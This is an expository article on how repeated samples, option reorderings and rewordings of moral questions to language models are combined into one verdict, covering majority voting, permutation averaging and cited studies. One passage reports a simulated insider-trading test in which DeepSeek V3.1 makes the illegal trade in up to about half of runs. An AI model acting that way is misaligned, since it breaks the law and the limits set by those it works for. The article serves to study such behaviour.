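# Combining repeated answers and reworded prompts into one moral verdict from a language model

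## What is combined into one verdict, and for what purpose?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Users ask these models moral questions to get advice, and researchers ask them to learn how the models will behave. Models often give different answers to the same question. A model may call an act permissible on one occasion and wrong on the next, and rewording the question or reordering the options can change how likely each answer is. Several methods turn these answers into a single one. The best known comes from work on arithmetic and commonsense tests, which have answer keys. Contested moral questions have no agreed key, so it is less clear what people can learn from the single answer.

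### From text to verdict

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The simplest way to choose the token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Most models instead draw at random according to the probabilities, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. Repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt repeatedly, can therefore give a different text each time.

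Temperature controls how random the draw is. In the standard formula, which *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets out, a token with score z gets the probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches 0, the draw becomes greedy decoding. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at T = 0.

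Temperature's effect on the final answer is harder to predict over a long reply than the two-token case suggests. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. Flattening a single two-way choice could not make DeepSeek's rate rise past one half and then fall.

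Part of the explanation is presumably that models write a lot before they answer. A reasoning chain is the text a model writes before its verdict, and the verdict is the answer someone reads from the output, such as "permissible" or "keep the promise". Each token depends on those before it, so two chains from the same prompt can diverge in the first sentence, one focused on a patient's trust and the other on a family's grief, and end in opposite verdicts.

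Researchers also need a method for extracting the verdict from a model's output. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed the model worked examples that gave the answer after the phrase "The answer is", and a small program then extracted whatever followed that phrase in each reply. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used the probabilities the model assigned to each option as its first token. This method gives a probability from one call, without repeated sampling, but it records the verdict before any reasoning, and models that elaborate first can reach different conclusions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, let models state a decision in free text and had a second model transcribe it. Transcribers from two model families agreed on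 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

These methods can disagree about the same reply. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, read replies to short moral stories twice, once by a fixed rule applied to the opening "yes" or "no" and once by a model that judged the whole sentence. When the question was plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), the two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies on average. When it was negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), they conflicted in 31.3%, because a "yes" to a negative question can mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't. Sampling more replies doesn't fix this, since the error comes from how they are read. The prompt's format also affects whether a reply contains a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sorted replies about interpersonal conflicts by who was to blame, with a further category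 for unclear replies. Unclear replies came mainly from prompts that left the format open, and prompts that forced a choice did not reliably produce them, so forcing a choice may well turn some hesitation into a verdict.

Developers now restrict some of these settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any non-default temperature and by default returns no reasoning text, though a summary is available on request. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists temperature and token probabilities as unsupported. An outsider can still prompt such a model a hundred times and count the verdicts, but only at the temperature the developer set.

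### Three ways of combining answers

In a self-consistency vote, the operator samples many reasoning chains from one prompt, takes the verdict from each and returns the most frequent one. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, sampled 40 outputs per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range.

Permutation averaging is meant to reduce the effect of option order on the verdict. The operator asks the question with the options in every possible order and averages the answers, matching them by content ("break the promise") rather than position ("the first option"). In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing two options flipped a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs on highly ambiguous moral scenarios.

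A paraphrase ensemble is a set of rewordings of one question whose answers the operator combines. It is meant to make the verdict depend less on phrasing. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone changed how often a model gave a particular verdict by up to 99 percentage points.

The three are nested. A cell is one wording in one option order. An operator can sample many chains in each cell, then combine across orders, then across wordings. The aggregation rule is the formula used to combine them, such as a vote, a mean of the probabilities, or a mean of their log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p). The aggregate is the single verdict or probability that results.

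### What the aggregate is for

One purpose of an aggregate is to measure a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to answer across the ways people may ask. The natural result is a number such as 0.6, preferably with its spread, and it need not be rounded to yes or no. Huang measured this with 1.35 million separate calls over twenty moral dilemmas, running each call at temperature 1 with no memory of the others. He argues that the calls therefore cannot coordinate, so agreement across different scales and wordings must come from a stable underlying disposition. That argument supports a disposition where the answers agree, but where they vary, Libert and colleagues point out that two hypotheses fit their data equally well. Either the model has a hidden policy and the wording adds error to it, or it has no underlying policy and its answers simply depend on the wording.

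A user with a decision to make needs one usable answer. A figure of 0.6 is of little use to a nurse who has to act. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the vote as among the simplest and most widely used ways to spend extra computation on a model's answer, and says that people usually treat it as a safe way to gain accuracy. On a mathematics problem, an answer key can show whether accuracy improved. On a disputed moral question, the only certain benefit is that two people who type the same question are more likely to get the same reply. That consistency is worth something, but the reply they both get can still be a bad one.

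The most ambitious purpose is to have the combined verdict stand in for idealized reflection, meaning the view the model would hold if it had thought the matter through. The hope is that accidents of phrasing and stray lines of reasoning cancel out when the answers are combined.

Idealized reflection is the process by which a judge would reach a view with full information, consistent reasoning and time to revise. A familiar model of it is reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) summarizes it, a person keeps revising principles and judgments about cases until the two no longer conflict. The person can drop an early judgment because there is a reason against it, no matter how often they were inclined to make it. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which likens the training of language models to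 this process, allows that several equilibria may be equally coherent, so the process need not have a single end point.

The same result can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose 60% of a model's replies favour breaking a promise. That figure may be a complete and correct measurement of how the model answers. But a user who is told only "break it" doesn't learn that the model was close to evenly split. Anyone interested in reflection would want to know whether the 60% had the better reasons, which the figure doesn't show.

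### How one recent study does it

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, June 2026) illustrates current practice. The study asked nine families of models to rank five possible responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as whether to disclose a colleague's spreadsheet error after management has praised the report. A program shuffled the responses before each prompt and afterwards mapped the ranking back to fixed labels, so that a preference for certain positions in the list would not be mistaken for a preference for certain responses. It then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on five virtues (practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance) by how close it was to a reference ordering for each virtue. A model's published profile is the mean of these scores over complete runs of the questionnaire.

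Each model had at least three runs and could have had up to ten. Sampling stopped early once the widest 95% confidence interval among the virtue scores was no more than 5 points either side, or once the rankings were consistent enough from run to run. Every model stopped after three to six runs, for a total of 44. Mean consistency was 90.3%, which means that two runs of the same model put about 90% of pairs of responses in the same order.

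This is careful work by the standards of the field, but it still leaves many choices to the operator. Five responses have 120 possible orders, so a handful of random shuffles covers only a few of them, and position effects add noise to the mean that more runs would reduce. The prompt's wording never changed, so the profile averages over order and chance but not over phrasing. The operator also had to choose the 5-point threshold, the scoring weights and the equal weight for every run. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos call the profiles "observed response patterns under a specified protocol" and decline to treat them as fixed properties of the models. That claim is reasonable for measurement, but it would be much too weak for anyone who hoped to learn what a model would conclude on reflection.

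### Well defined and privileged

A procedure is well defined if it determines one answer. It is privileged if the meaning of the question requires that procedure rather than its rivals. A procedure can be well defined without being privileged. For example, the mean, the median and the most common income in a town are each well defined, but they may differ widely, and a question about the "typical" income could refer to any of them. Only the median answers a question about the income that half the residents fall below.

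Being well defined is the easier condition to meet, though it takes some care. A vote without a rule for ties can fail to return a verdict, and a vote over forty random chains might give a different result when repeated. The operator can fix the second problem by defining the answer as the verdict with the highest probability in that cell, which the vote approaches as the number of chains grows. With rules for ties and for replies with no readable verdict, the procedure then determines one answer.

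Privilege is harder to establish, because the procedure needs choices that the moral question does not settle. A question about a promise does not determine a temperature of 0.7, forty chains or a particular list of rewordings. Such choices are called free parameters, and some are easier to justify than others. Whether a nurse may break a promise cannot depend on which option is printed first, so there is a reason to treat both orders alike, but there is no comparable reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.8. Free parameters are a problem only when sensible settings produce different verdicts.

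### A nurse's promise

Suppose an operator asks a model whether a nurse may break a promise to a dying patient to spare the family distress, and the model must choose between "break" and "keep". The operator uses three wordings of the question and presents the two options in both orders for each, which makes six cells. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each is the probability that the model's verdict is "break".

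| Wording | "Break" listed first | "Keep" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An operator who could not see the model's probabilities would estimate each cell by repeated sampling. With 100 replies per cell, the number Libert and colleagues used for their ambiguous cases, the standard error is at most 0.05, far too small to explain a gap like the one between 0.90 and 0.30. In every row, the probability of "break" is higher when that option comes first, by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. This changes the more likely verdict under wordings 1 and 2, but under wording 3 the model favours "keep" in either order.

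## What does a majority vote over reasoning chains show?

In the nurse example, every cell has a probability between 0 and 1, so a single run can return either verdict by chance. A self-consistency vote reduces this randomness within a cell. It cannot remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.30, because all its chains come from one wording in one option order. Whether the vote also makes the verdict more likely to be right depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Researchers can measure its effect on accuracy using questions with an answer key, but not directly on a contested moral question.

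### The formula and the reason for it

Suppose an operator samples m chains from one prompt and reads off the verdicts a₁, a₂, ..., aₘ. The vote that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 returns the answer a with the largest value of

Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over i = 1 to m,

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in the answer a, and 0 otherwise. In other words, the operator counts verdicts and takes the most common one. The probability that a model gives some verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it, and the count estimates that sum. The content of the reasoning drops out, so a careful argument and a muddled one get one vote each.

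The rationale is that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model is asked how far apart the stops are. The model's greedy answer was 40, because it left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. If the other chains give different wrong answers, 25 can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a model that is right only 30% of the time, but the correct answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are diverse.

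Majority voting raised accuracy on the tests of the time. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Gains on two sets of commonsense questions were smaller, at 1.7 and 6.3 percentage points. Weighting each chain by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% on GSM8K, so counting all chains equally did not reduce accuracy.

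This rationale doesn't carry over to a moral question with two options. If "keep" is the right answer, every wrong chain ends in "break", so the errors can't scatter across different answers, and the right verdict needs more than half the probability to win. Errors can scatter when a question has five options, but moral errors may well have a common source. A model that gives too much weight to the family's distress, for example, would tend to make the same mistake in many chains.

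### What the vote converges on

As the number of chains grows, the vote settles on whichever verdict is most probable in that cell. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how fast this happens. Let γ be the margin, meaning the probability of the most frequent answer minus that of the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. With K independent chains, the vote returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

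1 − (A − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

For two options with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the margin is 0.8, and 15 chains are enough to guarantee at least a 99% chance that the majority vote picks the more probable option. At 0.60 and 0.40, the margin is 0.2 and the bound requires 231 chains. At 0.51 and 0.49, it requires about 23,000. The bound is conservative, so fewer chains would do in practice, but the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. When the model is nearly split on a question, the result of a vote over forty chains still depends partly on chance.

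The vote therefore estimates the most probable verdict for a given model, prompt, temperature and parser (the rule or program that reads a verdict from the text). The proof does not address whether that verdict is true. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a high-confidence vote certifies that the result matches the model's most probable answer, not that it is correct. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote return it more consistently.

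The parser matters because someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that a group of equivalent answers can reach one half even when no single raw answer does. On a mathematics problem the grouping is usually obvious, since 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. Moral replies are harder to group. Suppose that 40% of a model's replies are "keep the promise", 35% are "break it" and 25% are "break it, but only after telling the patient". If these count as three categories, "keep" wins, but if the last two are merged, "break" wins by 60 to 40. Whoever sets up the parser has to choose between these groupings, and the choice is partly a moral one. An operator who thinks that telling the patient makes a moral difference will want three categories, while one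 who only needs to know whether the nurse may break the promise will want two.

Temperature is a more technical free parameter. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) finds that sampling diversity changes the distribution of answers, and with it both the accuracy the vote converges to and how fast it converges. An operator who raises the temperature is therefore estimating a different quantity, rather than exploring a fixed set of opinions more thoroughly.

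The effect of sampling settings varies a lot. Wang and colleagues found that voting helped on GSM8K across a range of settings. In the insider-trading simulation, Libert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone moved the rate of rule-breaking by up to 48 percentage points, with the largest change in DeepSeek V3.1. At temperature 0.6, that model broke the rules in 53.3% of single runs, so a majority vote over 11 runs would favor the illegal trade about 59% of the time. At temperature 0, the vote would almost never favor it.

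For at least five of the seven models in that test, though, the temperature would not have changed the majority verdict. Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% to about 30%, still below half. At every temperature, Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of runs and three models refused. Even DeepSeek's crossing of the 50% threshold is uncertain, since its 53.3% over 300 runs has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and repeated sets of 300 runs at one fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 points.

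### Eleven runs of the nurse's question

Suppose the operator samples 11 chains in each cell of the nurse example. An odd number rules out ties between two options. If one run returns "break" with probability p, the vote returns "break" when six or more of the 11 runs do, which has the binomial probability

Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of 11.

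| Cell | One run returns "break" | An 11-run vote returns "break" |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, "break" first | 90% | 99.97% |
| Wording 1, "keep" first | 30% | 7.8% |
| Wording 2, "break" first | 70% | 92.2% |
| Wording 2, "keep" first | 40% | 24.7% |
| Wording 3, "break" first | 20% | 1.2% |
| Wording 3, "keep" first | 5% | under 0.001% |

Voting pushes every probability away from one half, which makes the verdict within a cell more repeatable. Under wording 1 with "break" listed first, one user in ten would get the minority verdict from a single run, but almost nobody would get it from a vote.

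Majority voting can also widen the differences between cells. For wording 1, the gap between the two option orders grows from 60 percentage points to 92, and for wording 2 from 30 to about 68. For wording 3 it shrinks from 15 to about 1, because both orders already favour "keep". Adding more chains strengthens these effects. If a single run returns "break" 40% of the time, a vote over 101 runs returns it only about 2% of the time. With enough chains, wordings 1 and 2 would each give "break" every time in one order and "keep" every time in the other.

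So voting removes sampling noise, but it exaggerates any effect of the prompt that moves the model's probability of giving an answer across one half. Someone who read several single replies to wording 1 might notice that the model wavers, but the votes alone would make it look certain of one answer, then equally certain of the other when the options are swapped.

### How much there is to vote on

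A vote changes little if a model nearly always gives the same verdict. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, give some idea of how often this happens. They presented cases in which two patients need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney, and one has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of a case in ten separate sessions at temperature 1.

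The researchers then computed how often each configuration gave its own most common answer. The median across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Both extremes come from essentially the same question, whether the patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour, asked about slightly different cases. The 84% was on a five-point scale and the 63% on a seven-point scale, so part of the apparent certainty depends on how many answers the operator offers.

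Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20% and 14%, which are one divided by the number of options. These levels are a little low, because if ten answers were picked at random from five options, the most common answer would have an average share of about 38%. The observed figures are well above 38% too, so the models have clear leanings. If 63% and 84% were the true rates, and all the remaining replies went to one other answer, a vote over 11 runs would return the leading answer about 82% and 99.6% of the time.

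Answers to other moral questions vary much more by chance. In one scenario from Libert and colleagues, an assistant for a financial service must decide whether to tell a customer a detail of its data policy or only link to the policy. Six of nine models disclosed the detail about half the time. Those rates pool five wordings, so some of the split may arise because some wordings favor disclosure and others favor only linking. A vote within each wording would not remove that part of the split.

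### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of jurors choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each juror is right with the same probability p, and the votes are independent, so once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one juror's vote doesn't help predict another's. If p is above one half, the majority of three or more jurors is more likely to be right than a single juror, and that likelihood approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, it approaches 0.

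Reasoning chains are independent in a narrow sense, because each chain is a separate random draw once the operator has fixed the model, prompt and temperature. But p is then the model's chance of being right on that question, and the operator doesn't know p. Across many questions, the chains' errors are correlated.

Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs on four fifths of questions, and in 10% of runs on the remaining fifth. A single run is then right 74% of the time overall. A majority vote over 11 chains is right 80% of the time, and adding more chains won't raise that, because the vote reliably picks the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. Someone who treated the chains as 11 independent jurors, each with a 74% chance of being right, would expect the majority to be right about 96% of the time.

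Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers pile up in this way more often. Earlier comparisons had set reasoning models against models without reasoning that also differed in their training. Althoubi used Qwen3, a family of models that can answer with or without a reasoning chain from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The experiment switched reasoning on or off in models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and kept the prompt, sampling settings and grading the same. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times. With four further models from the Olmo and Gemma families, this made 74,944 samples.

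The main measure is a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers a.

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15. Then C = (4·3 + 2·1)/(6·5), or about 0.47. C would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same. On a moral question with only two options, C is always 1 because there is only one possible wrong answer.

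Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by between 0.035 and 0.431, with a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the larger model's index was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.297 without, and its answers took 334 distinct values with reasoning and 542 without. The index also rose on multiple-choice questions, where the options were the same in both modes. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of ten results in the same direction would be about 0.001. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true, and several of the individual differences could be noise. A more serious concern is that a reasoning model makes fewer errors, so the errors in the two modes come from different questions. Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where both modes made at least two errors. Nine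 comparisons had enough data, and reasoning raised the index in all nine.

Althoubi found that voting worked about as well with reasoning on as with it off. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for models with or without reasoning. Agreement among samples also remained informative in both modes. On questions where most samples were wrong, the vote was still right in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that may be chance.

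Giving more weight to chains with higher confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave different answers in only 1.5% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer token predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with it on. This is probably because the chain has already settled on an answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability reflects how firmly the answer was settled.

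On hard enough questions, majority voting can lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports 64 samples on each of the 198 problems in GPQA Diamond, which are graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. In the group of problems with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are small, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to current leading models. But the results contradict the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples. That claim holds only where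 the right answer is already the most probable one.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked what produces agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they used a model's other runs to estimate how often it was right and which wrong answers it gave most often. They then simulated independent answers with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the observed agreement. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. The GPT-4.1 data were collected differently, which may explain the difference between the models.

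A model's stable preference for a particular wrong answer to a question is therefore enough to explain most wrong consensus. The samples can be as independent as the jury theorem requires and still agree on an error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "agreement is graded evidence, not certification".

More reasoning by the same model is a weak check on such a preference. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over 16 responses from three reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. They then collected eight more responses and overturned the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. New responses from the same model rarely overturned the vote, and never did when the rule required seven of the eight to agree. Programs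 that the model wrote and the researchers ran did better, correcting 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturning no right ones when six of the eight had to agree. Running a program brings in something from outside the model's reasoning, and it's hard to think of an equivalent for the nurse's promise.

### Agreement without an answer key

All of these results come from questions that someone can grade. If a disputed moral question also has a right answer, even one that nobody can confirm, the jury theorem applies, but voting helps only if the model is more likely right than wrong on that question. A defender of voting could argue that a model whose verdicts on clear wrongs match nearly everyone's has some moral competence, and that perhaps we should presume it is also more likely right than wrong on harder questions.

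The science results give reason for caution about that argument. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. It beat chance on average, but voting still made it worse on most of the questions. A model's general competence is presumably least informative about its reliability on the questions where people want help.

If there is no right answer independent of anyone's standpoint, a vote cannot approach one, and "correct" needs another meaning, such as what the model would conclude on reflection. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies voting to questions of this kind. The model answers several times in each of several assigned roles, and the method keeps the largest group of equivalent answers within each role. The paper's proof shows that, if no answer is favored in advance, the largest group is the best estimate of the answer the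 model is most likely to produce in that role. It also shows that mistakes become exponentially rare if the probability of success is above one half, but on a subjective question someone must first decide what counts as success.

The healthcare study shows that two stable majorities can conflict. The models chose to decide randomly who should get the treatment in 82.6% of trials. In the earlier study from which Hosseini and colleagues took the kidney cases, 67.6% of the human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. A large enough vote would almost always return "decide randomly" from the models' replies and the patient without the habit from the human replies. If only one of these policies is right, sampling more replies from either group won't reveal which. Reasoning didn't bring the models closer to the human majority either, since the configurations with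 reasoning chose to decide randomly more often than those without.

The best argument for voting is that it can filter out some ordinary errors in moral reasoning. A verdict about the nurse depends on who asked for the promise, what the family already knows and who would be hurt by silence, and chains can get these details wrong in different ways. But a vote counts only conclusions, and does not test whether the premises most chains accept support the winning verdict.

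There is also some support from psychology. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people numerical questions about the world and then, without warning, asked for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The benefit was about a tenth of what another person's guess would have added when the second guess came immediately, and about a third when it came three weeks later.

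The usual explanation is that each guess contains a constant bias and a random error that varies. Averaging n independent guesses divides the variance of the random error by n and leaves the bias unchanged. Unlike a person guessing again, a new reasoning chain has no memory of the previous answer to anchor on. But the chains all share the same weights and prompt, so any bias from either appears in every chain. The guesses in Vul and Pashler's study could also fall on both sides of a true figure, with the average in between. There is no midpoint between "break" and "keep", so a vote can only choose the more common answer.

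Even without an answer key, agreement helps predict the model's next reply. If 11 out of 11 chains return "break", the operator can be 95% confident that the model answers "break" more than about 76% of the time in that cell. With 100 out of 100, the bound rises to about 97%. Low agreement is a useful warning. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated with low accuracy on GSM8K. On a moral question, a six-to-five count means the model was close to evenly split, so its reasons are worth reading.

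High agreement is less reassuring, because it applies only to the wording and option order under which the operator measured it. Under wording 1 with "break" listed first, at least ten of 11 chains would agree on "break" about 70% of the time. The operator could not tell from that count that the same model favours "keep" when "keep" is listed first.

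## What does averaging over the order of the options remove?

Under wording 1 of the nurse's question, the verdict changes with the order of the options, a problem that voting leaves in place and permutation averaging addresses. The weights in the average are easier to defend than most of an operator's choices, because the possible orders are few and can all be listed. But the method removes only effects that change with order. A model may also favor a particular letter, the word "no" or agreement with the proposal in the question, and reordering the options can leave those biases in place.

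Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* that reordering the options keeps the same words in the prompt but changes the position information the model attaches to each one. This changes how the words influence one another in the model's calculation, which can change the answer.

### The calculation and its cost

The operator writes the question once for every possible order of its n options. There are n! of these (n factorial, which is n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). With the answers matched by content, the averaged probability of an answer a is

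P(a) = (1/n!) · Σ P(a | σ), summed over all n! orders σ.

Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, tested this average on questions with an answer key. On a set of English comprehension questions, it raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from 61.2% to 68.3%. FlanT5-3B, which was much less sensitive to order, improved only from 86.7% to 87.3%. Order sensitivity fell to exactly zero in every test because the average is the same whichever order the operator starts from. Even a program that always picked the first option would have zero order sensitivity after averaging. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because a preference for a position carries no information about the right answer. The separate answers must therefore have reflected some knowledge of the content.

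A correction that needs less computation is to estimate a model's general preference for each letter and adjust for it. Liusie and colleagues also tried this, but it reduced the order sensitivity of the same Llama model only from 0.67 to 0.58. Most of the sensitivity evidently varied from question to question, so a single adjustment couldn't remove it.

The drawback of the full average is its cost, which rises steeply with the number of options.

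| Options | All orders | Orders in one cyclic set | Number of cyclic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 24 |

A cyclic set of orders takes fewer calls than using every possible order. The operator moves the first option to the end and repeats this until the original order returns, so ABCD gives BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every option then occupies every position once, so a fixed preference for one position helps each option equally. With two options, the cyclic set already contains both possible orders, so it is the same as the full set.

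Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example of the cancellation. They asked which of four sets of items would be most useful at home during a power failure. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, chose whichever option came first in each of the four cyclic orders. But when its probabilities were averaged over those orders, the right answer, flashlights and batteries, got 0.38 and the next option got 0.24. The rule for selecting the example required the average to be right, so the example shows how the method works but is little evidence of how often it succeeds. Over 1,200 questions, averaging four orders raised this model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%.

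A cyclic average can still depend on order, because rotating ABCD never produces DCBA. Khan and colleagues compared the average over the rotations of one order with the average over the rotations of its reverse. At ordinary 16-bit precision, the two averages chose different answers on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Single orders from the two sets disagreed 42% and 28% of the time, respectively. With three or more options, the choice of cyclic set can therefore change the answer. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), which tested models that take audio input, voting over all orders improved on voting over a cyclic set.

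Random orders are another way to save calls. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared ten balanced orders with ten random ones for models that grade texts on a five-point scale, and found no clear difference in ten of the twelve comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position too often, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often.

When the operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, averaging can use the same number of samples as a self-consistency vote. Instead of sampling 100 chains in one order, the operator can sample 50 in each order. For wording 1, this estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.04.

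According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reordering is the only workable remedy when a provider returns only text, but Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) found another in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*. Adding "I don't know" as an option raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on a set of science questions from 65.3% to 71.4%. This remedy is riskier on a moral question, because a third option may draw more replies away from one side than from the other.

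### Why every order gets the same weight

The weights in an average are usually a free parameter, but here symmetry determines them. Suppose an operator gave a weight of 0.7 to the order with "break" first and 0.3 to the other. Under wording 1, the result would be 0.72 in favour of "break". If the operator swapped the weights, the result would be 0.48, and the verdict would become "keep". Nothing in the moral question justifies favouring one order over the other, and only equal weights give the same result when swapped.

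The argument extends to any number of options, n. Relabelling the options can turn any order into any other, so weights that don't change under any relabelling must all be equal. There are n! orders and their weights add up to 1, so each weight is 1/n!. This works because the set of orders is finite and reordering any member gives another member. The possible rewordings of a question don't form such a set, so their weights are harder to justify.

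Unlike the argument for voting over chains, this one doesn't assume that the model is usually right, but it does assume that no option belongs in a particular place in the list. That seems correct for "break" and "keep". It's less obvious for "never", "sometimes" and "always", where only two of the six orders read naturally, and an operator might reasonably average just those two. Symmetry also doesn't determine which options to offer or whether to average probabilities, log-odds or votes, since all three methods can treat the orders alike.

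### What an average of 0.60 means

For wording 1, the average is (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60, a probability the model doesn't give in either order. Several explanations fit the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30.

The model may weakly favour breaking the promise and also strongly favour whichever option comes first. The preference for the first option adds to the model's stance in one order and works against it in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels that preference and leaves the stance.

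The model may instead be indifferent between the options, so that their position determines its answer. If position had an equally strong effect in both orders, an indifferent model would give complementary figures, such as 0.80 and 0.20, which average to 0.50. For an indifferent model to average 0.60, the effect would have to be stronger when "break" comes first.

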